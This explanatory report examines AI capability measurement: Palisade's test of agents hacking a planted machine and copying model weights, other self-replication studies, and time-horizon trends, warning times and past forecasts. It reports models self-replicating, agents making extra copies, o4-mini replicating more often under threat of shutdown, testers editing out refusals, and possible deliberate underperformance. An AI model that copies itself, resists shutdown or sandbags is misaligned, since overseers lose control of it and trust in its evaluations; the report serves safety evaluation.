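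The AI Security Institute said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions. No newer replication results seem to have come out by December 2026, which leaves the public series more than a year behind the frontier. This gap is unfortunate because a different test suggests that one of the weak stages improved very quickly in the months after the last published results.

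### Palisade's test of successive releases

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the same self-replication test on three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). An agent started on one machine and had to break into a second through a flaw that the researchers had planted. It then had to copy a language model and a scaffold onto that machine and get the copy to answer a request. All six models had the same simple scaffold and target.

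The researchers recorded eight milestones, four for breaking in and four for copying. This table gives the share of runs that reached the later ones, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model and release date | Gained full control of target | Found the weights | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 100% | 97% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
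| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 96% | 89% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, Nov 2025 | 91% | 92% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 94% | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |

The end-to-end rates rose from 6% to 16% to 81% for Claude, and from 0% to 0% to 33% for GPT. Almost none of this came from better hacking. Every model gained control of the target in more than 90% of its runs, so that stage was already too easy to distinguish them. The models instead improved at moving very large files, installing software and getting a model to run. AISI had found in 2025 that setting up copies was a weak stage, so the bottleneck is probably not specific to Palisade's set-up.

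The rates are approximate because each model had only 36 to 85 usable runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. Neither interval is close to the result for the first model in its family.

The agent achieved the 81% under favourable conditions, though. The targets were deliberately weak, with one easy flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally have. The researchers told the agent where to find the target, which they had equipped with the expensive chips that a large model needs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding machines with such chips that are both reachable and vulnerable, but they did not test this.

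The six Claude and GPT models also cannot access their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead of themselves. The test left out the theft of a closed model's weights, which might be the hardest stage for a frontier model. It also ended as soon as the copy answered, so it didn't measure whether the copy could survive.

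Counting refusals as failures greatly lowers the success rate of some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its rate falls from 33% to 15%. Opus 4.6 refused in only four of 40, and its rate falls from 81% to about 72%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring capability, because someone might find a way around them. ARC Evals had the same aim in 2023, but its staff edited refusals out and let the run continue. Excluding runs assumes that the remaining ones are typical. The researchers used seven wordings of the request, and if a model refused some wordings more than others, the remaining runs are a skewed sample.

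The rates may also be too low. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tune the scaffold for it, and doing either could raise the success rate.

The open-weight models in the study did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of its runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in under three hours and without human help. This single demonstration shows that a chain of copies is possible, but doesn't establish how often one would succeed. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had a success rate of 19% at the first copy, and its copies had rates of 9% and then 6% against later targets with different flaws. Because these models used a different scaffold and could hand the copying to a second agent, their rates are not strictly comparable with those for Claude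 and GPT.

### What testers would have concluded from each kind of record

Imagine three testers in November 2025, just after the release of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. (Nobody was in this position, because Palisade did not publish its comparison until May 2026.)

A tester with only the latest end-to-end result would have known that Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of runs and GPT-5.1 in none. Like any one-off test, that result would not have shown what to expect next.

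A tester with all the end-to-end rates from before February would have seen Claude's success rate rise from 6% (2 of 36 runs) to 16% (6 of 37) in six months, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even if the tester had treated the rise as real, a straight line would have predicted about 21% for February and steady exponential growth about 28%, both far below the actual 81%. GPT's two earlier rates were both zero, so the tester would have had no trend to extrapolate.

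The stage-by-stage results would have been much more alarming for Claude. The share of runs in which the agent copied the weights had risen from 22% to 86%, and the share in which it started the copy had risen from 11% to 70%. Chance cannot plausibly explain changes of that size. Of the 31 runs in which Opus 4.5 failed, 20 failed at the last step, when the copy had started but did not answer. A tester could have worked out that fixing this step would raise the overall success rate from 16% to 70%. Something close to that then happened, as the success rate among runs that reached the last step rose from 23% with Opus 4.5 to 85% with Opus 4.6.

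For GPT, however, the same kind of record would have been misleading. GPT-5.1 copied the weights less often than GPT-5 and started a copy only once in 85 runs. A sensible tester would have concluded that OpenAI's models were not getting closer to self-replication, but four months later GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in a third of its runs. A tester who had just watched Claude improve so quickly at the same steps might have been more careful, but nothing in the GPT results indicated that this improvement was coming.

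So stage-by-stage scores seem useful for locating the remaining obstacles and showing how much a single improvement could help, but they are less useful for predicting when it will come. Even in the favourable case, the warning would have been short, since Opus 4.6 came out only three months after Opus 4.5. It would also have depended on someone running the test promptly and on the models not underperforming on purpose. Developers would not have been obliged to act on the warning either, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped replication from the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards.

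### Replication studies that do not join up

Several other groups have measured something they call self-replication, but most of their results can't be added to the series. For example, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded 70% of the time. That is far above the rates for GPT-5 and Opus 4 in Palisade's test, but Pan and colleagues had given the agent direct access to the target machine.

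The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested agents that managed an overloaded online service on a group of computers they could already control. The instructions told them to restore normal service and referred them to an operations manual, but did not mention copying. An agent counted as having replicated if it started another instance of itself, which took little more than an ordinary administrative command.

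Claude 3.7 Sonnet started extra instances in all ten of its trials in the Shanghai test. That test has very little in common with Palisade's, where Opus 4, a newer model from the same company, scored 6%, so plotting the two results together would wrongly suggest that the ability to self-replicate collapsed in 2025. A human engineer would also normally start extra instances of an overloaded service, so the Shanghai test measures a choice at least as much as an ability.

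The laboratory's more useful measure is probably how often agents made more than the three copies the task required. Qwen-2.5-72B did so in every trial, and the Claude models never did. Some of the laboratory's other findings rest on very little data. When the researchers told OpenAI's o4-mini not to use the cluster's resources, its replication rate fell from 90% to 20%. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown and replacement, the rate rose to 30%. They take this as a sign that survival pressure makes the agent more willing to break rules, but each condition had only ten trials, so the increase amounts to one run.

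Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) designed *SOCK* to be a standard benchmark for replication. Its five tasks range from an agent copying its own code within a folder to copying it into a neighbouring container, a sealed-off environment on the same network. The eight models tested passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. The benchmark doesn't test whether agents can obtain money or computing power, which the researchers considered too complex to simulate.

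*SOCK* would be hard to use as a longitudinal baseline because its overall score combines success with speed, stealth and economy. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two, yet they tied for first place with 52.76 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last with 7.58, because it was slow and overran its budget on some tasks. A future model could therefore score much higher without being able to do anything new. The number of tasks passed would be a cleaner measure to track over time, but with only five tasks, models would soon reach the maximum.

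*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) uses yet another definition, in which a model has to write the program for a small new language model that can reproduce itself. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, and the offspring of their programs also replicated. The five models designed replicators, but none of them copied itself.

Even results from the same benchmark may not be comparable if the scoring rule changes. According to Air and colleagues, the original RepliBench paper reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. Under this rule, a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has a slightly better than even chance of passing, if the attempts are independent. Plotting that 50% on the same chart as a success rate for single attempts would therefore be misleading.

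The Shanghai laboratory's second round of tests shows how easily results can stop being comparable over time, even within one institution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* seven months after the first version, partly because they expected rapid progress to bring sudden changes in behaviour. They introduced a new replication scenario, in which the agent is under constant threat of termination, and tested 13 models, none of which were in the 2025 report. If a score in the new scenario is higher than the old ones, the difference could come from the models, the scenario or both. Running the new scenario on two or three of the 2025 models would have been enough to start separating the two effects.

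## Turning repeated measurements into growth rates and warning time

Testers can use a series of comparable results to estimate how fast a capability is growing and how long it will take to reach a higher level. The estimate's reliability depends mostly on how much time the series covers.

### Why a longer record gives a better rate

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it is easiest to count their growth in doublings. If a tester plots doublings against the release date of each model, steady growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per year. Real models fall above or below the line, partly because tests are noisy and partly because some models are better than others of the same age. The fitted slope therefore misses the true one by some amount, and its standard error is the typical size of the miss:

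standard error = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s is the scatter, meaning the typical distance of a model from the line, t is a model's release date, and t̄ is the average release date. The sum adds up the squared distances of the dates from their average, so it grows quickly as the dates spread out. With only one model, the sum is zero and the formula is undefined, so one measurement gives no rate. Two models give a rate but no estimate of the scatter, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points.

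Suppose that the true growth rate is three doublings a year, which is a doubling time of four months, and that the scatter is half a doubling. (This is a realistic amount. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32 to 106 minutes, implies a standard error of slightly under half a doubling.) If the models come out at even intervals, a tester's estimate will land within two standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time:

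| Record | Standard error, in doublings a year | Likely estimates of the growth rate | Likely estimates of the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models over 6 months | 1.34 | 0.3 to 5.7 a year | 2 to 38 months |
| 12 models over 6 months | 0.92 | 1.2 to 4.8 a year | 2.5 to 10 months |
| 4 models over 3 years | 0.22 | 2.6 to 3.4 a year | 3.5 to 4.7 months |
| 12 models over 3 years | 0.15 | 2.7 to 3.3 a year | 3.6 to 4.5 months |

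With twelve models spanning three years, a tester can estimate the doubling time to within about half a month, whereas four models from the past six months could fit almost any growth rate, from explosive to nearly flat.

Most of this improvement comes from covering more time. In the middle rows, four models spread over three years give a much better estimate than twelve models crowded into six months. To match the precision of the bottom row within six months, a tester would need about 500 models. A tester could instead reduce the scatter by using more tasks and runs, but with four models, the scatter would have to fall to about 4% of each model's horizon. That is probably impossible because models of the same age really do differ.

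The table also makes the short record look more precise than it is, because it was calculated as if the tester already knew the scatter. Someone with only four models has to estimate the scatter from those four points, and the standard correction widens the margin of error from 2 to 4.3 standard errors. With that margin, the tester could not rule out that horizons were shrinking. The correction makes little difference with twelve models.

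METR's real record looks fairly similar to the three-year example. On the 228 tasks, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months, for the doubling time since 2023. The match is only rough because METR uses a different method to calculate its interval, repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs.

The formula uses the date each model was released, not the date it was tested. Testing an old model therefore provides an early measurement no matter when the test takes place, as long as someone can still run the model.

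The formula also assumes a constant growth rate. If growth speeds up, a long record gives a precise average of past rates that may be too low for the present. Using only recent measurements gives a current rate, but a very uncertain one. To detect the change, testers have to compare two slopes, each with its own error. If they split the twelve models into an earlier and a later half, the slopes have to differ by about 1.2 doublings a year before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A fall in the doubling time from four months to three adds only one doubling a year, so it would go unnoticed. Testers who want to know whether progress is accelerating therefore need a long record even more than those who only want a rate.

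### An acceleration in the cyber record

AISI has published a series of measurements in which the estimated growth rate changed a great deal within months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The study focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gives every model the same limited amount of text so that the results are comparable.

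In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from when reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Horizons would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were well above either trend.

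Part of the drop from eight months to 4.7 could come from the choice of period, since a fit that included slower years before late 2024 would give a longer doubling time. The two later models are better evidence that something changed, because AISI had already fixed its trend when it tested them, but AISI was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

A trend based on so few models could depend heavily on one of them, so AISI refitted the line with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produced the February result. But leaving out models would not reveal an error that affects all of them. Every long horizon in the series depends on the same six tasks of eight hours or more, which may be unusually easy for AI and for which AISI had only a few human timings.

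AISI also compared its result with METR's software data. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months. This agreement is moderately reassuring because the tasks are different, but the models overlap and the two organisations use much the same method, so they could share some errors.

AISI warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and later results support that warning. A horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025 would have reached eight hours around August 2027 at the February rate, or about the end of 2028 at the November rate. Yet within a year of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 was completing five of them on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, and six tasks are too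 few to establish a horizon, but anyone who had planned around either date would have been ready much too late.

The record also showed a change that did not coincide with a new release. AISI runs two simulated attacks on small company networks, one with 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. A series with only one measurement per named model would not have shown this improvement.

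### From a growth rate to warning time

A tester who has a growth rate and a current reading can calculate the warning time for any threshold on the same scale:

warning time = D × log₂(H / h)

D is the doubling time, H is the time horizon at the threshold, and h is the best model's horizon today. The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the threshold.

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the level above which METR's 228 tasks stop giving reliable measurements, and the threshold is 167 hours, about one working month. This threshold is only an illustration, and there is no evidence that models become dangerous at that point. It is 10.4 times the current horizon, or 3.4 doublings away. The warning time is about 24 months with the seven-month doubling time from METR's 2025 study, and about 12 months with the 3.6-month doubling time from the November 2026 update by Kinniment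 and colleagues.

Now suppose that the threshold calls for a safeguard that takes 18 months to build:

| Doubling time | Warning time from 16 hours | If work on the safeguard starts now | Latest horizon at which work can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | Ready 6 months early | 28 hours |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | Ready 6 months late | 5 hours |

The last column may be the most useful for a developer, because it converts the forecast into the time horizon at which work has to start. At the slower rate, the developer can wait until models reach 28 hours. At the faster rate, work has to start at about five hours, roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. At that rate, a developer who first looked at the trend when models reached 16 hours would already be six months late.

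A longer record also makes the estimate of warning time much more precise. In the earlier example with a true doubling time of four months, a tester with four models from six months would put the warning time anywhere between seven months and more than ten years, a range too wide to help decide when to start an 18-month safeguard project. With twelve models over three years, the range would be 12 to 15 months. The tester would know that the safeguard would be late and could start it immediately or look for something quicker.

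Errors in the level of the horizons also matter more for warning time than for the growth rate. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the threshold is a score on the same test, the error cancels out because it affects both the current horizon and the threshold. But if the threshold is a real-world task, such as completing a month of research, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the warning time by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

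The gap between tidy test tasks and messy work can shift the projected date of reaching a threshold much further. Naam estimated a 33-fold gap between METR's chart and OpenAI's own work. If that gap is real and stays constant, a threshold defined by OpenAI's kind of work is about five doublings further away than it appears on the chart, which adds 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam's comparison for the best models of September 2026 gives a ratio of 133, which would add about 25 months. A tester who ignores this gap will probably raise the alarm too early, at least for capabilities that depend on messy work.

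An acceleration shortens the warning time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. If time horizons also grew faster by the same factor, a warning time of 24 months at the old rate would shrink to 12, with a range of about 8 to 18. Even the longest of these would leave no spare time for the 18-month safeguard.

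Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reports that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

Delays also shorten the usable warning time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and often publishes later than that, and the developer may already have been using the model internally for some time. A two-month delay is tolerable with a 24-month warning but uses up a sixth of a 12-month warning.

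### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts based on these records are now old enough to compare with events. The best known is METR's 2025 extrapolation of when AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of the research, gives the predicted range as 2027 to 2031. None of those years has arrived, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but researchers can check whether models are on schedule.

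Recent models are well ahead of the seven-month trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have given about three hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12, and about eight hours by November 2026, when the strongest models could reportedly finish tasks lasting a working week, or about 40 hours. The later figures come from different tasks and are very uncertain, but even the lower end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above the three-hour forecast. If the recent doubling time of 3.6 months continues, models will reach a time horizon of a working month around mid-2027, at the early end of the predicted range.

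People who expected much faster growth than the trend did worse in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt calculated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

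*AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, also predicted faster early progress than occurred. In one version of its forecast, each doubling took less time than the last. When *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter noted that this version predicted a horizon of four hours by the end of the year. Another pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

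The errors in early 2026 were in the opposite direction. On 14 January, Cotra predicted the longest horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up recently, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

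Opus 4.6 came out within weeks of the forecast and got halfway to its median. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours, it could solve 14 at least some of the time. On 5 March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could still be measured. The November results suggest that the January median was too low, and that the March guess will prove too high unless a model released in December more than doubles the horizon.

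A purely mechanical forecast would have done rather well over the same period, but only with the right choice of data. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods. Applying each of them to Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 gives these forecasts for a year later:

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
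| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

Extrapolating the trend since 2023 gives a forecast very close to a working week. The best forecast is easy to identify afterwards, but nothing in the January data showed that 2023 was the right place to start. The three forecasts differ by a factor of almost five, so anyone extrapolating the trend still had to use judgment.

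Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to choose a method more systematically by testing six on past data before making forecasts. They fitted each method to older models, used it to predict the scores of newer ones and compared the errors. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for the best models. Predicting a model's Elo rating first, and then its test score from that rating, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Elo ratings are based on which of two models' answers people prefer. A method that replaced Elo with a summary of several benchmarks did slightly better, but Elo ratings were available for more models.

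In February 2025 they used the Elo method to forecast three tests of agents. They made separate forecasts for models with a simple scaffold and for the best publicly known set-ups. The table compares these forecasts for January 2026 with the results that leading models had reached by then:

| Test | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best set-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% | About 81% |
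| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | No forecast | Above 1 |

The SWE-bench and Cybench results are for Claude Opus 4.5. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong human solution, and Pimpale and colleagues did not expect AI to reach it until about December 2026. Their 95% confidence interval, August 2025 to May 2033, included the outcome, but a range of almost eight years is not much use for planning.

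The forecast was slightly too high for software repairs and clearly too low on the other two tests. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too conservative. They had fitted it mostly to models that improved through larger training runs, just as reasoning models were starting to improve by using more computation while answering. They had also tested the methods over short periods, some as short as two months, so they had little evidence of how well any of them would work a year ahead.

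This record is too small to show whether extrapolating trends is more accurate than judgment, and the two are hard to separate because the people making judgments had all seen the trends. For 2025, simple extrapolation was more accurate than expecting an explosion. Since then, progress has been faster than the long-run trend predicted, and experts who adjusted the trend upwards in January 2026 did not adjust it enough. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was better at AI research and improving faster than he had realised.

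For anyone relying on warning time, underestimating the growth rate is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes the threshold look further away than it is. Developers could allow for this by planning around the fastest rate that the data plausibly support, although they will then sometimes build safeguards well before they need them.

Forecasts can also move faster than institutions can respond. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers a milestone at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Within three months, one forecaster's median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new tasks and newly tested models. A government that had planned an 18-month project around the earlier forecast would have lost most of its spare time.

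### Whether the acceleration is an artefact of the scale

If capability scales lack equal units, an apparent acceleration may come from the scale rather than the models. For example, the measured horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6. In hours, that increase is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but in doublings it is slightly smaller than the step from o3 to Opus 4.5. The data do not establish which unit is correct.

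An apparent acceleration could also come from how researchers built the test. METR measured the oldest models mainly on tasks lasting seconds and later ones on tasks lasting minutes or hours. Because small gains on each step compound over a long task, horizons could start growing faster as models moved from short tasks to long ones, even if the models were improving steadily. Indexes that combine many benchmarks have a similar problem, because researchers began adding many new reasoning tests around the time reasoning models appeared. If both kinds of chart bend upwards in 2024, they may share a distortion rather than provide independent evidence of faster progress.

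The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian gives the objection some support. Their difficulty curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so horizons could grow quickly through that range with little improvement in the models. But the curve is close to straight above 30 minutes, and the best models had already passed that point by early 2025, so the flat stretch does not explain the growth since then. Their scale, too, depends on an assumption, that a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task. A different assumption would change the scale's spacing.

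This seems a serious problem for claims about the size of an advance. For example, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale calculated from many benchmarks. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if a point near the top of that index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

The objection has less force against forecasts of dates. Suppose the threshold is success on half of a fixed set of month-long tasks. The day models reach it is the same whether the chart uses hours, doublings or any other scale that keeps the models in the same order. Similarly, AISI found that two models beat its trend, meaning they reached a certain level earlier than the trend implied, which is true on any such scale.

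The choice of scale affects the forecast because a forecaster has to decide whether to extend hours or doublings as a straight line. Imagine readings of four, eight and 16 hours at seven-month intervals. If the doubling continues, the readings reach 167 hours in 24 months, but a straight line in hours through the last two readings takes 11 years to get there. The past record is the main guide to which scale is better. METR compared three curves on models from 2019 to March 2025: a straight line in hours, an exponential, and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. All three look similar over a short enough period, so testers need a long record to tell them apart.

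Even a long record cannot show when the growth will stop. METR considered an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, but found no sign of levelling off in its data. When such a curve is fitted to the early part alone, tiny differences in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

The scale may also stop working for very long tasks. Cotra points out that teams routinely divide up a month-long project, though a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split. Many long projects may therefore be collections of shorter tasks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of any length by having some agents plan and hand out work to others. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months, but thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software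 projects. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring such projects by how long they take a large team instead of one person.

If Cotra's extreme case is roughly right, the last doublings before a working month could take hardly any time. In the earlier illustration, the effective threshold would be about 80 hours instead of 167. The warning time, measured from 16 hours, would then fall from 24 months to about 16 months at the slower growth rate, and from 12 months to about eight at the faster one.

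## Whether the early record can be reconstructed later

METR built much of its time-horizon trend retrospectively, by running old models on newer tasks. This is a serious objection to starting early, because other testers could apparently wait until they know which abilities are dangerous and then do the same.

Waiting to test a model has some advantages. Researchers knew much more about testing agents in 2025 than in 2019. An old model also cannot have seen the answers to a task written after its training ended, whereas a newer model might have.

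### How METR measured the old models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of METR's study, describes the very short tasks added for the oldest models. These are questions about single steps in software work, such as which file probably contains a password, which team should look into an alert, or which word is missing from a line of code. METR staff wrote 71 of these questions, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. They timed colleagues with a special web app because METR's usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is too much for a two-second task.

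The models were a bigger problem than the tasks. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested two later models that OpenAI advertised as equally capable, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. Two of the earliest points on the chart therefore come from substitutes, and outsiders can no longer check how closely the substitutes match the originals.

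GPT-2 was still available but could not process enough text to work with METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on all the longer tasks without running it. This seems reasonable, because the far more capable GPT-3 substitute actually scored zero on them, and leaving out GPT-2's assumed zeros made almost no difference to the results.

Errors in these early points probably matter little for the long-run trend. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released a little over six years later, had one of about 110 minutes. That is 11.7 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. If GPT-2's true horizon was four seconds, the doubling time becomes 6.9 months. A twofold error in the oldest point therefore changes the doubling time by about 10%, and by somewhat less when METR fits a line through all the models.

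METR checks the full trend against growth since 2023, without the very short tasks. The two trends differ by about 20% in the revised study, up from 11%, but they still agree fairly well.

The reconstructed record does not show what people could do with each model when it came out. Most of the models ran in the same basic METR scaffold, which is the right choice for comparing models. But the GPT-3 substitute often failed because it could not write commands in the format the scaffold required, even after a reminder. Someone who wanted useful work from GPT-3 in 2020 would have built tooling to work around its weaknesses.

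A record reconstructed by testing old models also comes too late to inform decisions that people have already made, though it can improve later forecasts. When METR's researchers recommended extrapolating from graded tasks in 2023, they had no trend from such tasks to extrapolate, and neither did anyone else until 2025.

### What dropped out in January 2026

METR's revision of its task set shows how quickly old measurements become hard to repeat. METR had time horizons for 33 models on the old tasks but re-estimated only 14 of them on the new ones. It says it left out the others because they were no longer publicly available, needed significant changes to the scaffold, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. Leaving out models far from the frontier hardly affects the trend, but the number of frontier models in the record also fell from 17 to 11.

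GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 all dropped out of the record because of the scaffold. GPT-2 dropped out even though anyone can download it, so keeping a model available is not enough to keep it there. Someone also has to connect it to current testing software, and that takes more work as the software changes.

Two other models, o1-preview and a version of the original GPT-4, remain in the new record because METR ran them on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them. Without that run, the record would probably have started eight months later, with the GPT-4 of November 2023.

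For the three models from before 2023, METR carried the old estimates over to the new chart. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. The unchanged doubling time is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the first three points are the same in both versions. Still, reusing them probably did little harm, since all the added tasks come from HCAST, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would almost certainly have failed them.

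### How a new test changes old results

The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old tasks and about 61 times as long on the new ones. The two models came out 29 months apart, so the doubling time between them fell from 6.2 months to 4.9.

The revision also removed an apparent improvement. On the old tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 for the March version. On the new tasks, the two are almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. The confidence intervals overlap heavily in both cases, so the original difference may have been noise. But anyone studying progress during 2023 would reach different conclusions from the two versions of the test.

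Readers can easily mistake a revision like this for news about AI. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* describes the faster estimates as the most relevant news in the update, and puts current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Some of that acceleration was already in the old data, since METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year. The new tasks shortened the estimate to 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

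METR could separate the effects of its new tasks and new testing software only because it could still run enough models on both the old system, Vivaria, and the new one, AISI's Inspect. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, a 35% drop that is as large as the first GPT-4's drop in the whole revision. GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and METR suspects that the scaffold there worked slightly better for them.

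On the new tasks, however, the software made little difference. METR ran three models on both systems, and the horizons were six and five minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. METR is therefore probably right that the tasks, together with ordinary noise, caused most of the revision. If it had changed the tasks and software at once without rerunning any models, nobody could have separated the effects of the two changes.

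### Anchor tasks and linked tests

Testers can prevent much of this confusion with anchor tasks, which they keep unchanged across versions of a test. Suppose last year's model passed half of the old test and this year's model passes half of a new, harder one. The totals show no progress. But if last year's model passed 50% of the tasks that appear in both versions and this year's passes 80%, the newer model has clearly improved.

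Of the 170 tasks in METR's original version, 115 have the same definition in the new one. METR revised the human completion times for some of these, but that doesn't affect whether a model passed. Old results on the 115 tasks are therefore still valid for all 33 models, including those that nobody can run any more. A tester could use these results to compare the old models with newer ones on these tasks alone, after allowing for the change of software.

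Anchor tasks become less useful over time because strong models eventually pass all of them and because tasks can leak into training data. METR keeps most of its tasks private partly to prevent such leaks. A record lasting many years therefore needs a series of test versions, each sharing some tasks with the one before, and linking each version to the last adds some error.

Tests with no tasks in common can still be linked if some of the same models have taken both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this for 38 benchmarks and 179 models. Its data are 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The researchers assume that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

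score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

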